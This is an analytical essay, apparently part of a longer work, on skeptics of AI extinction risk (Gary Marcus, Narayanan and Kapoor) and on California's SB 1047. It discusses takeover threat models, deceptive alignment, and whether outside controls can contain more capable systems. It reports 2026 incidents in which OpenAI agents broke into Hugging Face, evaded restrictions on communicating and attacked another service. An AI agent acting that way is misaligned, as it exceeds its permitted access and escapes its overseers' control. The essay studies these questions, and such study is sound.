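Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Marcus reviewed the book for the *Times Literary Supplement* and, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, condensed his advice to "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted and answered the review's main points in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

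Marcus agreed with the book that AI might go rogue, that nobody knows how to make machines reliably behave as people want, and that finding out will be very hard. He thought superintelligence might come relatively soon, and that the short-term benefits of AI may not be worth the long-term risks. He therefore accepted much of the standard argument about capability and unintended goals, and some of the argument about failed oversight.

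He then reduced the book's case to three premises:

1. Superintelligence will inevitably come, and it will be smarter than people.
2. Any AI smarter than every human will inevitably seek to eliminate all humans.
3. People can do nothing to stop this except not build it.

Marcus mostly accepted the first premise but thought the other two were much less certain than the book claims. He objected to the second on the grounds that existing AIs have shown no malice. Mowshowitz replied that the book predicts indifference, and that people destroy many things they have nothing against because those things are in the way. He is right about the book, so evidence about malice does not rebut its argument. Marcus was still right to object to "inevitably", though the word comes from his own summary and Mowshowitz would have stated the premise more cautiously.

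Marcus disputed the third premise, arguing that a superintelligence might win a war with humanity but would not be certain to. He also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of stringing together improbable events, in which the AI builds biological weapons, blackmails everyone in its way and escapes detection throughout. Mowshowitz answered that the AI in the book tries several approaches and keeps others in reserve.

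A hypothetical plan with four steps, each as likely to fail as to succeed, would work about 6 per cent of the time. If an AI could try ten such plans, and the failure of one had no effect on the rest, the chance that at least one worked would be about 48 per cent. But a failed attack might well alert people, who would then fight back, as Marcus expected. The disagreement is therefore more about whether people would notice the early attempts and act on them than about multiplying probabilities.

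Marcus had already called Coxon's account of the thinking inside the laboratories disconcerting and plausible, though exaggerated about timing. On 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon resigned, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* and accepted that at least some of the companies believe the warnings. But he does not think machines are trying to take over, or will be any time soon. They are not yet superintelligent, though he presumes they eventually will be. Even if machines were superintelligent, were trying to take over and could not be unplugged, he argued, someone would still have to explain how motive and intelligence together lead to the death of every human. He had never seen anyone do this with "nuance and sophistication".

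The post's full title denies only that AI will kill everyone by 2030, which is compatible with considerable worry about later decades. Marcus's doubt about motive also covers less than it seems to, because instrumental convergence does not require a wish to rule. OpenAI's agents showed no sign of such a wish when they broke into Hugging Face.

### Survival without control

Marcus gives one probability for extinction and another for catastrophe. An AI takeover that killed fewer than 1 per cent of people but left the rest permanently unable to decide their own future would count as neither.

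Marcus doubts extinction mainly because humans are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the globe. Those are good reasons to expect some people to survive, but much weaker reasons to expect them to be in charge, since conquered peoples have often survived but lost their land and government.

A low estimate of extinction is compatible with a much higher chance of losing control to AI. Suppose that AI could cause extinction only after people had permanently lost control. The chance of extinction would then be the chance of losing control multiplied by the chance that everyone dies as a result. If the chance of extinction is 3 per cent and half of such losses end in extinction, the chance of losing control is 6 per cent. If only one in ten does, it is 30 per cent. So for any given chance of extinction, the more likely people are to survive losing control, the more likely they must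 be to lose it. This example does not show what Marcus believes, because he has not published the figures needed for the calculation and his 3 per cent came from the scenario about Musk.

If some of Marcus's other arguments are right, and machines have no motive to take over or people would win the fight, then both extinction and loss of control are unlikely. But he has been less sure about these points. In the 2023 essay he wrote that "we haven't a clue" whether very intelligent machines would be dominating. He also accused LeCun of circular reasoning for assuming that humans will always set the agenda when the question is whether they can. The same objection applies to anyone who treats a low chance of extinction as proof that people would stay in control.

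### The demand for a route to extinction

A common reply to Marcus's demand uses chess. An amateur playing a grandmaster can confidently predict defeat but not the moves, since anyone who could predict them all would play as well as the grandmaster. By the same reasoning, a less capable side can't be expected to foresee how a more capable one will beat it. A panellist in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* made a related point about invention, saying that humans are dangerous because 10,000 of them left naked on the savanna would eventually develop nuclear weapons, not because someone gave them guns.

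Marcus once made much the same reply. In 2023 he wrote that his failure to think of a compelling scenario while sitting on his couch didn't mean it wouldn't happen, and that arguments from "poverty of the imagination" have a bad record. In a comment reproduced by thezvi in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubts that AI will lead to extinction on its current course, but he also allows that this may be a failure of imagination.

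The reply shows that the lack of a detailed route is only weak evidence against extinction, but it doesn't provide any evidence for extinction. People trust the prediction about chess because they have seen many games and both players start with the same pieces. A grandmaster with a king and one pawn would usually lose to a competent amateur with a full set. An AI that depended on power stations and chip factories run by people would also start at a disadvantage, and nobody knows how much intelligence would make up for that. According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions unsettled, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

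The reply also assumes there would be a contest, which Marcus doubts when he questions the machines' motive. Even if humans were certain to lose, they would not necessarily die out. Someone who predicts extinction needs a further reason to think the winner would kill everyone or use up what people need to live. The chess comparison therefore supports a warning about loss of control better than one about extinction.

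### Whether the warnings made the companies richer

In his September post, Marcus also accused "Doomers" of making the leading AI companies wealthier and more powerful through a decade of warnings. Whenever they say that AI will kill everyone, he wrote, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". He considers the resulting concentration of power highly dangerous in itself. He also complained that the research the "Doomers" paid for had produced no working solution to the core problem.

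LeCun's and Gebru's accusations were about regulation. Marcus says the warnings help the companies by attracting money, which could happen even if everyone giving the warnings were sincere. Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* and presents extinction as a story that the industry imposed.

The best evidence for the accusation is how the companies were founded. Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders of DeepMind to their first funder, according to The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025), and Altman has said he played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Transformer's *Book Review* calls the early warnings about AI's power "not just alarming, but intoxicating". So it is quite plausible that people who set out to prevent a disaster hastened the work they feared. How much they hastened it depends on whether others would have built the same systems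 a little later, which is much harder to establish.

The claim about investment is weaker. Investors who hear that a technology could overpower humanity may conclude that it will be valuable, but they also hear about sales, new products and rivals' progress, and Marcus offers nothing to separate these influences. In November, Marcus (2026) wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that the industry's profits "remain elusive". The two claims are compatible, since a company can raise enormous sums and gain political power while losing money.

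This accusation reflects a change in Marcus's attitude. In March 2023 he wrote that criticising people for worrying about the "wrong risks" helped nobody and that the problem needed "all hands on deck". By September 2026 he thought that constant talk of the end of the world had made matters worse, and he listed the pause letter, which he had signed, among the Doomers' publicity successes.

If extinction warnings reliably brought in money, Coxon's should have brought in a lot, because it reached far more people than earlier ones. Ten weeks later, on 16 November, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Game over, man?* that the AI bubble seemed to have popped. He attributed the fall in technology shares largely to Nvidia's expected retreat from financing the industry and to AI companies' struggle to profit, so the episode is not a clean test of his theory.

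## Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, from misuse to loss-of-control incidents

Unlike Marcus, who estimated the chance of extinction and later raised his estimate, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor decline to give a number because they think nobody has a sound basis for calculating one. The two Princeton computer scientists had mostly written about the present-day effects of AI, in their project AI Snake Oil, before they turned to AI's longer-term future. Three essays, from April 2025, November 2025 and September 2026, show how their view of loss of control changed.

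### April 2025: AI as a normal technology

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. A laboratory can improve a model quickly, but companies then have to turn it into products, and other organisations have to rearrange their work before the products make much difference. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned factories around production lines.

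Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, which is a large part of the standard argument's first claim. But they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People who fear superintelligence expect a capable enough system to gain power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, and they thought people could do this without any technical breakthrough. They doubted that AI would be much more capable than people using AI, except at a few tasks such as chess, and they expected customers to reject poorly controlled AI because it would make too many mistakes.

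Part III of the essay covers five kinds of risk. The first is accidents, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave mainly to the companies that build and use AI, with regulation to fill the gaps. They mention three ways this could go wrong. Competition could make every company careless. One company could become so large that its mistakes did catastrophic damage, for example if a single agent ran almost every consumer device and destroyed people's data. Or an agent could escape from a fairly obscure company and copy itself. They had considered an escaping agent fifteen months before the Hugging Face intrusion, but they classed it as misalignment, the risk they took least seriously.

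In an arms race, competitors deploy increasingly powerful AI with too little oversight, because the careful ones would lose. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an old problem with known remedies. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers neglected safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media turned out worse, because proving that a feed caused a particular harm is hard. In this respect, tests inside an AI laboratory are more like social media than driving, since outsiders can't see most of what goes wrong. But Narayanan and Kapoor were less concerned about races to develop AI than about races to deploy it, and they left military AI out of their analysis.

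They ended Part III with systemic risks, such as entrenched bias, mass job losses in particular occupations, inequality, concentrated power, surveillance and the decline of the free press. They wrote that these risks matter far more than the catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology. They thought such harms were extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. Like Gebru and Bender, they blamed people and organisations that use AI to advance their own interests.

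### Why the defences against misuse go outside the model

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think these refusals will always be easy to get round, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. In their example, a criminal who wants to trick an employee of a large company with a fraudulent email searches social media, picks a target and asks a model to write a persuasive message. Each step could be part of ordinary marketing, and only the criminal's own software connects them. Refusing to write any persuasive emails would stop the model from helping the criminal, but it would also make the model useless to honest customers.

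Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences where the attack arrives. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training already protect people against human fraudsters, and controls on buying dangerous materials make it harder to build a biological weapon. They also want defenders to have powerful AI, so that a software company can find and fix flaws in its own software before an attacker exploits them. In April 2025, they thought that progress in automated flaw detection tended to favour defenders.

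Their argument works particularly well for phishing, because filters cost little and one missed email rarely does irreparable damage. It is weaker for harms that nobody can filter out or undo once they start.

The same reasoning leads Narayanan and Kapoor to favour resilience, society's capacity to take a shock and keep working, over nonproliferation. Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, through measures such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. If nearly everyone depended on a few permitted models, one flaw would expose them all, as happened when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relied on keeping AI away from malicious people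 would also have few other defences if a model's weights leaked.

They acknowledged that this choice involves a tradeoff. Open models help defenders and spread power, but they would make a superintelligence harder to contain, while central control has the opposite effects. They cautiously recommended openness and told policymakers to be ready to change course. They also appealed to the liberal principle that a state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle helps explain why people with no commercial interest oppose some AI safety laws. But it also counts against early action on any danger that experts still dispute, and it does not settle who should bear the consequences if the doubters are wrong.

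### "Speculative risk"

Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI systems sometimes act against the intent of their developers or users, such as when a chatbot gives toxic answers. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay they called catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discussed. They considered a risk speculative if its true probability might be zero and further research could show that it is.

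Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and the 2 per cent reflected imprecise measurements, which later observations improved. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war. An analyst might put that risk at 10 per cent over the next decade, but more observation probably wouldn't settle the matter, because the outcome depends on future events.

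Narayanan and Kapoor group catastrophic misalignment with the asteroid because the case for it depends on assumptions that research could test. In a famous thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to make more. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible, which might steal them or ignore traffic laws. They argue that its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, and that nobody would put a system like that in charge of anything important.

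Tests can catch an AI system that misbehaves openly, but a system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass them all. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged this possibility, which researchers call deceptive alignment, and said that leading models had already shown some deception. They called deceptive alignment "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, because developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect deception. They also argued that defences against misuse would work against a misaligned system, since a well-protected power grid is harder for anyone to attack.

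The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, had published a very different forecast in the same month: *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate AI research and soon build superintelligence. That summer, the nonprofit's members answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* and made two objections to the category of speculative risk.

They argued, first, that it is incoherent, because forecasts of nuclear war are not solidly grounded either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone who knew the whole future would put both nuclear war and AI catastrophe at either 0 or 100 per cent. In both cases, an unknown fact, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could change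 the estimate completely. They admitted that AI is the harder case but considered this a difference of degree.

They also argued that even if the category made sense, neglecting the risks in it would be a mistake. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps in the debate about the new coronavirus. One extrapolated from its rapid spread in Wuhan, while the other thought predicting a global pandemic required too many unproven assumptions. The AI Futures Project thinks people in the second camp made the common error of being very uncertain about a danger and then acting as if they were certain there was none. Its members acknowledged that some alarms prove false, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910.

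The first objection shows that the line is blurred, but the distinction can still be useful. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the assumptions behind a catastrophe are true, and a 50 per cent chance of the catastrophe if they are. The overall risk is 5 per cent whatever the kind of uncertainty, but the kind matters when someone has to decide whether to wait. If research will test the assumptions before the danger can arrive, waiting carries little risk and may prevent an expensive mistake. Astronomers, for example, had seven years to watch the asteroid. If the first clear evidence of misalignment is a powerful system that already resists correction, waiting is useless. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether there would be early warning of misaligned AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, cautious adoption, which would provide it, while the AI Futures Project expects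 a rapid acceleration, which might not.

The AI Futures Project acknowledged that Narayanan and Kapoor had not explicitly told policymakers to neglect speculative risks. The two had asked for more research, monitoring and whistleblower protection. But they rejected the usual way of weighing an uncertain catastrophe, multiplying its harm by its probability, because there are no similar past events or precise models from which to estimate the probability. They preferred policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions proved wrong. That is sensible for measures with small downsides, but it tends to rule out a measure with large downsides that would be worthwhile only if the danger were real.

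### Control without alignment

The AI Futures Project agreed that outside controls on AI systems are valuable while AI is close to human level. In *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But the project's members did not expect such controls to work against a far more capable system.

They illustrated this with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides adversaries into Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password will stop everyone else, but nothing will stop Mossad. Organisations that do face such opponents use more than computer security. The CIA, for example, also tries to make sure its employees are not Russian spies. The AI Futures Project thinks AI developers similarly need systems that don't want to defeat them.

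The analogy assumes AI will outmatch its overseers as much as Mossad outmatches a private person, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. It also leaves out the defender's advantage they had stressed. A developer can at least partly inspect a model, whereas an agency can't look inside an employee's head. Even so, controls that worked against one generation of systems may fail against the next, and success so far is weak evidence that they won't.

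The AI Futures Project also disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI would be adopted cautiously. Narayanan and Kapoor had based this partly on about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The AI Futures Project answered that the least cautious users set the pace of adoption. It cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their hospitals, and the untested update that made xAI's Grok abusive that July. It expected AI laboratories to be among the most important adopters, because they face little regulation and start using their latest models quickly.

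This was a serious problem for the normal-technology view, which depends on a long delay between a system's invention and its widespread use. A laboratory may start using a system almost as soon as it builds it.

### November 2025: common ground with the authors of *AI 2027*

Narayanan and Kapoor did not accept that point at first. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they repeated that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so they saw less reason to worry about how fast capabilities were growing. They also devoted a section to why it was hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*. They wrote that people can hold contradictory worldviews, and that each side can find its own almost self-evident.

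Yet the two groups had already begun to find some agreement. In July, Kapoor had attended a workshop at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini wrote a first draft based on conversations there and elsewhere. Narayanan, Kapoor, Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland then rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

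The six authors agreed that nobody has solved alignment for current AI. On the present course, they wrote, AI systems will remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations don't detect. People should therefore treat every system as possibly misaligned and give none enough power to cause a catastrophe. Current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions. Several AI companies plan to automate their own research, and the six agreed that if this led to rapid improvement in secret, it would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. They wanted developers to report their safety measures and incidents, independent auditors to evaluate the systems, and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

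Narayanan and Kapoor already accepted some of this, having written in April that alignment was too unreliable to be the main defence. On two points they went further than before. In April they had been fairly confident that developers could detect deception, but now they agreed that evaluations often miss misalignment. They had also said that the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's effects on society. Now they agreed that very rapid, secret progress inside a company could be catastrophic, even before anyone sold a product.

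Much of the agreement covered only the period before "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they all considered AI a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if strong AGI arrived within the next decade, their framework would have failed. These disagreements remained:

- **When strong AGI will arrive.** Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it soon, and thought people would outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.
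- **Whether AI research can run away with itself.** The authors of *AI 2027* expected automated research to produce an explosion of capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the need for real-world data and feedback to slow it down, though they had acknowledged elsewhere that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved this kind of self-improvement.
- **Whether control can replace alignment.** Narayanan and Kapoor thought alignment was helpful but that other controls would also help manage AI's effects. The authors of *AI 2027* agreed about weaker systems, but they expected those controls to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman, which made alignment essential.
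- **Whether flaws in reliability will last.** The authors of *AI 2027* thought developers would probably fix them within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it would take much longer.

*AI 2027* added that people might one day reasonably hand important decisions to AI, once developers had rigorously shown it to be safe.

Agreement between opponents doesn't make a forecast right, and some of their shared forecasts have held up poorly. They wrote that before strong AGI, AI would not be able to work by itself for long periods. That forecast had begun to fail by May 2026, when Kapoor and Narayanan described mounting evidence in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that agents could work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help. The opponents also wrote that AI would probably still be unable to make independent scientific discoveries in early 2029, but by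 October 2026 it had solved open problems in mathematics.

### May 2026: misuse without extraordinary measures

That month they also answered the journalist Derek Thompson. In the essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published on 6 May, Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. By their account, he accepted that AI would affect employment slowly, but thought cyberattacks and biological weapons justified extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release.

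In their reply of 21 May, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that AI poses misuse risks. They said slow adoption does not protect against these risks, because an attacker can cause harm without first reorganising a company. Their case for resilience depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. They asked for especially strong justification when a government acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They wrote that nuclear nonproliferation has been enforceable to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, but that AI has no comparable bottleneck.

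Narayanan and Kapoor accepted some restrictions, such as voluntary testing of models before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. They also warned that governments that failed to invest in resilience would have to resort to harsher and less effective measures.

A person can support Narayanan and Kapoor's policies without sharing their view of the technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique from 2026, rejects as deeply wrong the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. The critique still accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because a country whose adversaries are improving their attacks cannot safely slow its own defences.

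In the debate with Thompson, the imagined attackers were people. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Platformer described it as the first publicly known attack that an autonomous AI agent system had designed and carried out.

### September 2026: what they got wrong and what they maintain

Kapoor and Narayanan published their essay on loss-of-control incidents on 14 September. By then, other cases had become public. OpenAI agents had communicated with one another despite restrictions and had attacked a second software service. The essay was more than 13,000 words long and was their most substantial work on AI safety since April 2025. In it, they admitted several mistakes.

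Narayanan and Kapoor had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face caused harm while still in testing, but according to the September 2025 guide, risks begin at a later stage.

They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. In 2025 they expected market forces to encourage good control, but OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid breaking into another company and still failed to prevent it. They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how these companies govern themselves, to end what they call a "move fast and break things" attitude.

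Finally, they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They attribute this to giving too little weight to "jaggedness", the tendency of a system to be excellent at some tasks and poor at others. Even if average progress is slow, a dangerous skill can improve quickly. In 2025 they thought automated flaw-finding favoured defenders. They now find it plausible that capable agents will give attackers the advantage, and although they are not certain, they think there is enough evidence to require urgent action. The AI Futures Project had wanted them to apply similar reasoning to misalignment.

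But they maintain much of their original view, including that dangerous abilities develop continuously, with warning signs. The rogue agents attracted wide publicity while they were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan also credit AI safety advocates with keeping up pressure on the companies.

The incidents support this idea, but less strongly than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. People can study only the incidents they discover, and they are more likely to discover agents that hide badly. The warning was also slow and indirect, because the public learned of the intrusion days later and from Hugging Face, not OpenAI. The warning will be useful only if companies respond to it, and Kapoor and Narayanan leave open whether public anger will change how companies behave.

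They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and prefer to identify particular dangers and defend against each. They consider cyberattacks urgent because agents can carry them out autonomously. They want similar investment in defences against biological risks and military AI, although in 2025 they had left out military AI and had said that bioterrorism was no more an AI risk than an internet risk. This approach makes the problem manageable, but it offers little protection against dangers nobody has anticipated, and they had just admitted to misjudging one they had listed.

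Kapoor and Narayanan still think companies would do more good by spending extra money on control than on alignment. But they no longer present control as achievable without new discoveries. They write that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but that control is not a solved problem and will need more research as agents become more capable. This moved them closer to the view, long held by AI safety researchers, that existing methods would not be enough.

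### How far they moved, and why

Narayanan and Kapoor came to accept loss of control more fully in three ways. They called it a real and ongoing possibility in November 2025, and later said it had happened. They supported measures against it that would cost companies money. They also extended their reasoning to what AI does by itself, since agents can attack without anyone choosing the target. But they have not clearly reversed their April 2025 ranking, which placed catastrophic misalignment below inequality, concentrated power and other systemic harms.

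Narayanan and Kapoor now accept most of the standard argument's claims about agents and unintended goals, at least for systems that already exist. They also accept that oversight can fail, but they attribute this to inadequate effort and do not conclude that oversight must fail against a more capable system. They therefore accept that loss-of-control incidents can occur, but they think people can contain them and are not persuaded that the loss of control would become permanent and global.

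The order of events suggests that the incidents changed Narayanan and Kapoor's minds more than argument did. In the summer of 2025, the AI Futures Project told them that AI laboratories would adopt new systems fast and that careless companies would set the pace. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their claim about deployment almost unchanged. They gave it up only after agents escaped during testing, and they attribute the change to new evidence. The argument may still have helped them understand that evidence when it arrived.

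Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors on the joint essay said they had discovered points of agreement rather than persuaded one another, and their largest disagreements remained. But writing the essay required Narayanan and Kapoor to state publicly that any AI system might be misaligned and that tests might not reveal it. Ten months later, they could treat the incidents as a failure of both alignment and security without contradicting anything they had signed.

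The incidents alone do not explain the shift in Narayanan and Kapoor's concerns, because the same incidents left LeCun unconcerned. One difference is that Narayanan and Kapoor had said in April 2025 that they were trying to make predictions that could show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. Another is that they had already argued that the same defences would work against criminals and misaligned machines. When the attacker turned out to be a machine, they could extend their existing concern about cyberattacks without first accepting that AI might destroy humanity.

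## California's SB 1047 and the dispute over misuse

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that people will misuse AI, but they would put most of the defences outside the model. In 2024 California's legislature tried to put more of the burden on the companies that build models. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care that their models did not cause or help cause a catastrophe. Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that LeCun, Ng and Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill, while Hinton and Bengio supported it. LeCun opposed it even though he had called misuse a legitimate concern the year before.

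### What the bill required

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also applied to anyone who spent more than $10 million, and at least 3 × 10^25 operations, retraining such a model. The duties concerned "critical harm", which meant any of these:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
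- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other comparably grave harms to public safety

The bill dealt with misuse in its weapons clause and with loss of control in its clause on limited oversight, which covered what a model might do by itself. Developers would also have had to report a model that acted "other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. A skeptic could have asked Wiener to drop the clauses about autonomous models and keep the rest, but neither Li nor Ng discussed those clauses in their articles against the bill.

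Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, build in a way to shut it down, write a safety plan and publish a redacted version of that plan. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

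A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have cost a developer up to 10 per cent of the price of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that would have been up to $10 million and then up to $30 million, plus damages. According to Brookings, a late amendment requested by Anthropic allowed the state's attorney general to sue only once a critical harm was imminent or had happened.

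### The veto

Both houses passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he criticised the bill for covering models based on their size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

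The point about small models supports adding a rule for them, but it is a weak reason to drop the rule for large ones. The point about settings applies better to hospitals and banks than to the harms the bill listed, because someone planning an attack with a general-purpose chatbot may not be using it in a setting that a regulator supervises.

### Whether the harm was likely

On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill. They warned that powerful models could widen access to biological weapons and enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Hinton endorsed their letter. LeCun replied that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, according to VentureBeat. He attributed this to their inexperience and "wild overestimates" of their employers' lead.

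The employees' examples were of misuse, so LeCun's argument that machines have no wish to dominate did not apply to them. He doubted that models would soon be capable enough to make such misuse a serious threat. His concession about misuse therefore covered scams and propaganda, which he expected society to manage, but gave little support to a law about mass casualties.

Ng doubted the harm too. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, his letter after the veto, he complained of "science fiction narratives of dangerous AI superintelligence". He also cited Melanie Mitchell's view that people now use the term "AI safety" for speculative risks with little basis in science. But under the bill's definition of critical harm, a model would only need to give a capable criminal substantial help, which does not require superintelligence. Ng had better grounds for asking for evidence that models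 could give such help, since little existed in 2024.

In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) argued that the bill failed to address "the very real issues it was authored to solve". She did not mention extinction or argue that the listed catastrophes were unlikely, so her opposition to the bill is not evidence that she dismisses the danger. The harms she named were bias and deepfakes, and she was alarmed that the bill left them out. Wiener's answer, in Goldman's report, was that other bills dealt with those and "You can't do everything in one bill". Newsom wrote in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous month.

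### Whether developers were the right target

Ng's main argument would apply even if the harm were likely. His *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for bombs, they would stop making useful motors. He wanted legislators to regulate applications instead, and cited Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety isn't a property of a model. Li likewise objected that no developer can predict every use of a model.

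Ng supported laws against misuse when they targeted the people responsible. In TIME's *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024), he welcomed a US Senate bill on non-consensual deepfake pornography and federal action against fake product reviews. His 2023 list of AI's dangers had left out misuse, so by 2024 he was conceding more about it. But both measures addressed harms that had already happened and had identifiable culprits.

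The bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that nobody would misuse a model, and it excluded harms to which the model had not materially contributed. Gary Marcus made this point in *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open letter to Li, adding that developers had already promised much of what the bill required. He kept supporting the bill after late amendments weakened it, although in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* he wrote that the changes "broke my heart". Marcus is the clearest example of a skeptic whose fear of misuse led him to support legal duties for developers.

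Regulating applications works when a company has a product to sell and can be required to prove it safe, as a blender maker can. Terrorists do not seek approval, and building a biological weapon is already a crime, so a rule about applications adds little against the worst kinds of misuse unless it covers someone other than the attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor would regulate the seller of dangerous biological materials or the owner of the power grid. That is a real alternative to SB 1047, but like the bill, it puts duties on businesses that intend no harm, so it gives up the principle behind Ng's motor analogy.

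### Whether open-weight models would suffer

Li feared that the shutdown requirement, which she called a "kill switch", would devastate open-source development because programmers would not build on a model that someone might delete. She also thought it would cut students and academics off from models they need. Ng argued that legal uncertainty would force companies to hire "armies of lawyers", which free projects could least afford. According to Lovely (2024), LeCun asked whether the bill would end California's technology industry. The bill also threatened the openness that he sees as the remedy for control by a few companies.

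The version of the bill that reached Newsom required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, so the fear about shutdown does not apply to it. The threshold also excluded most open projects. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices. Li admitted that academic models fell below the threshold, though she hoped public investment would one day bring them above it.

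The objection still holds in a more limited form. SB 1047 would have required developers to test how other people might modify a model, and to take reasonable care over copies outside their control. Kapoor and colleagues had warned that such duties are hard, perhaps impossible, for developers of open models to meet. Ng likewise wrote that there was no known way to stop people from retraining an open model to remove its safeguards.

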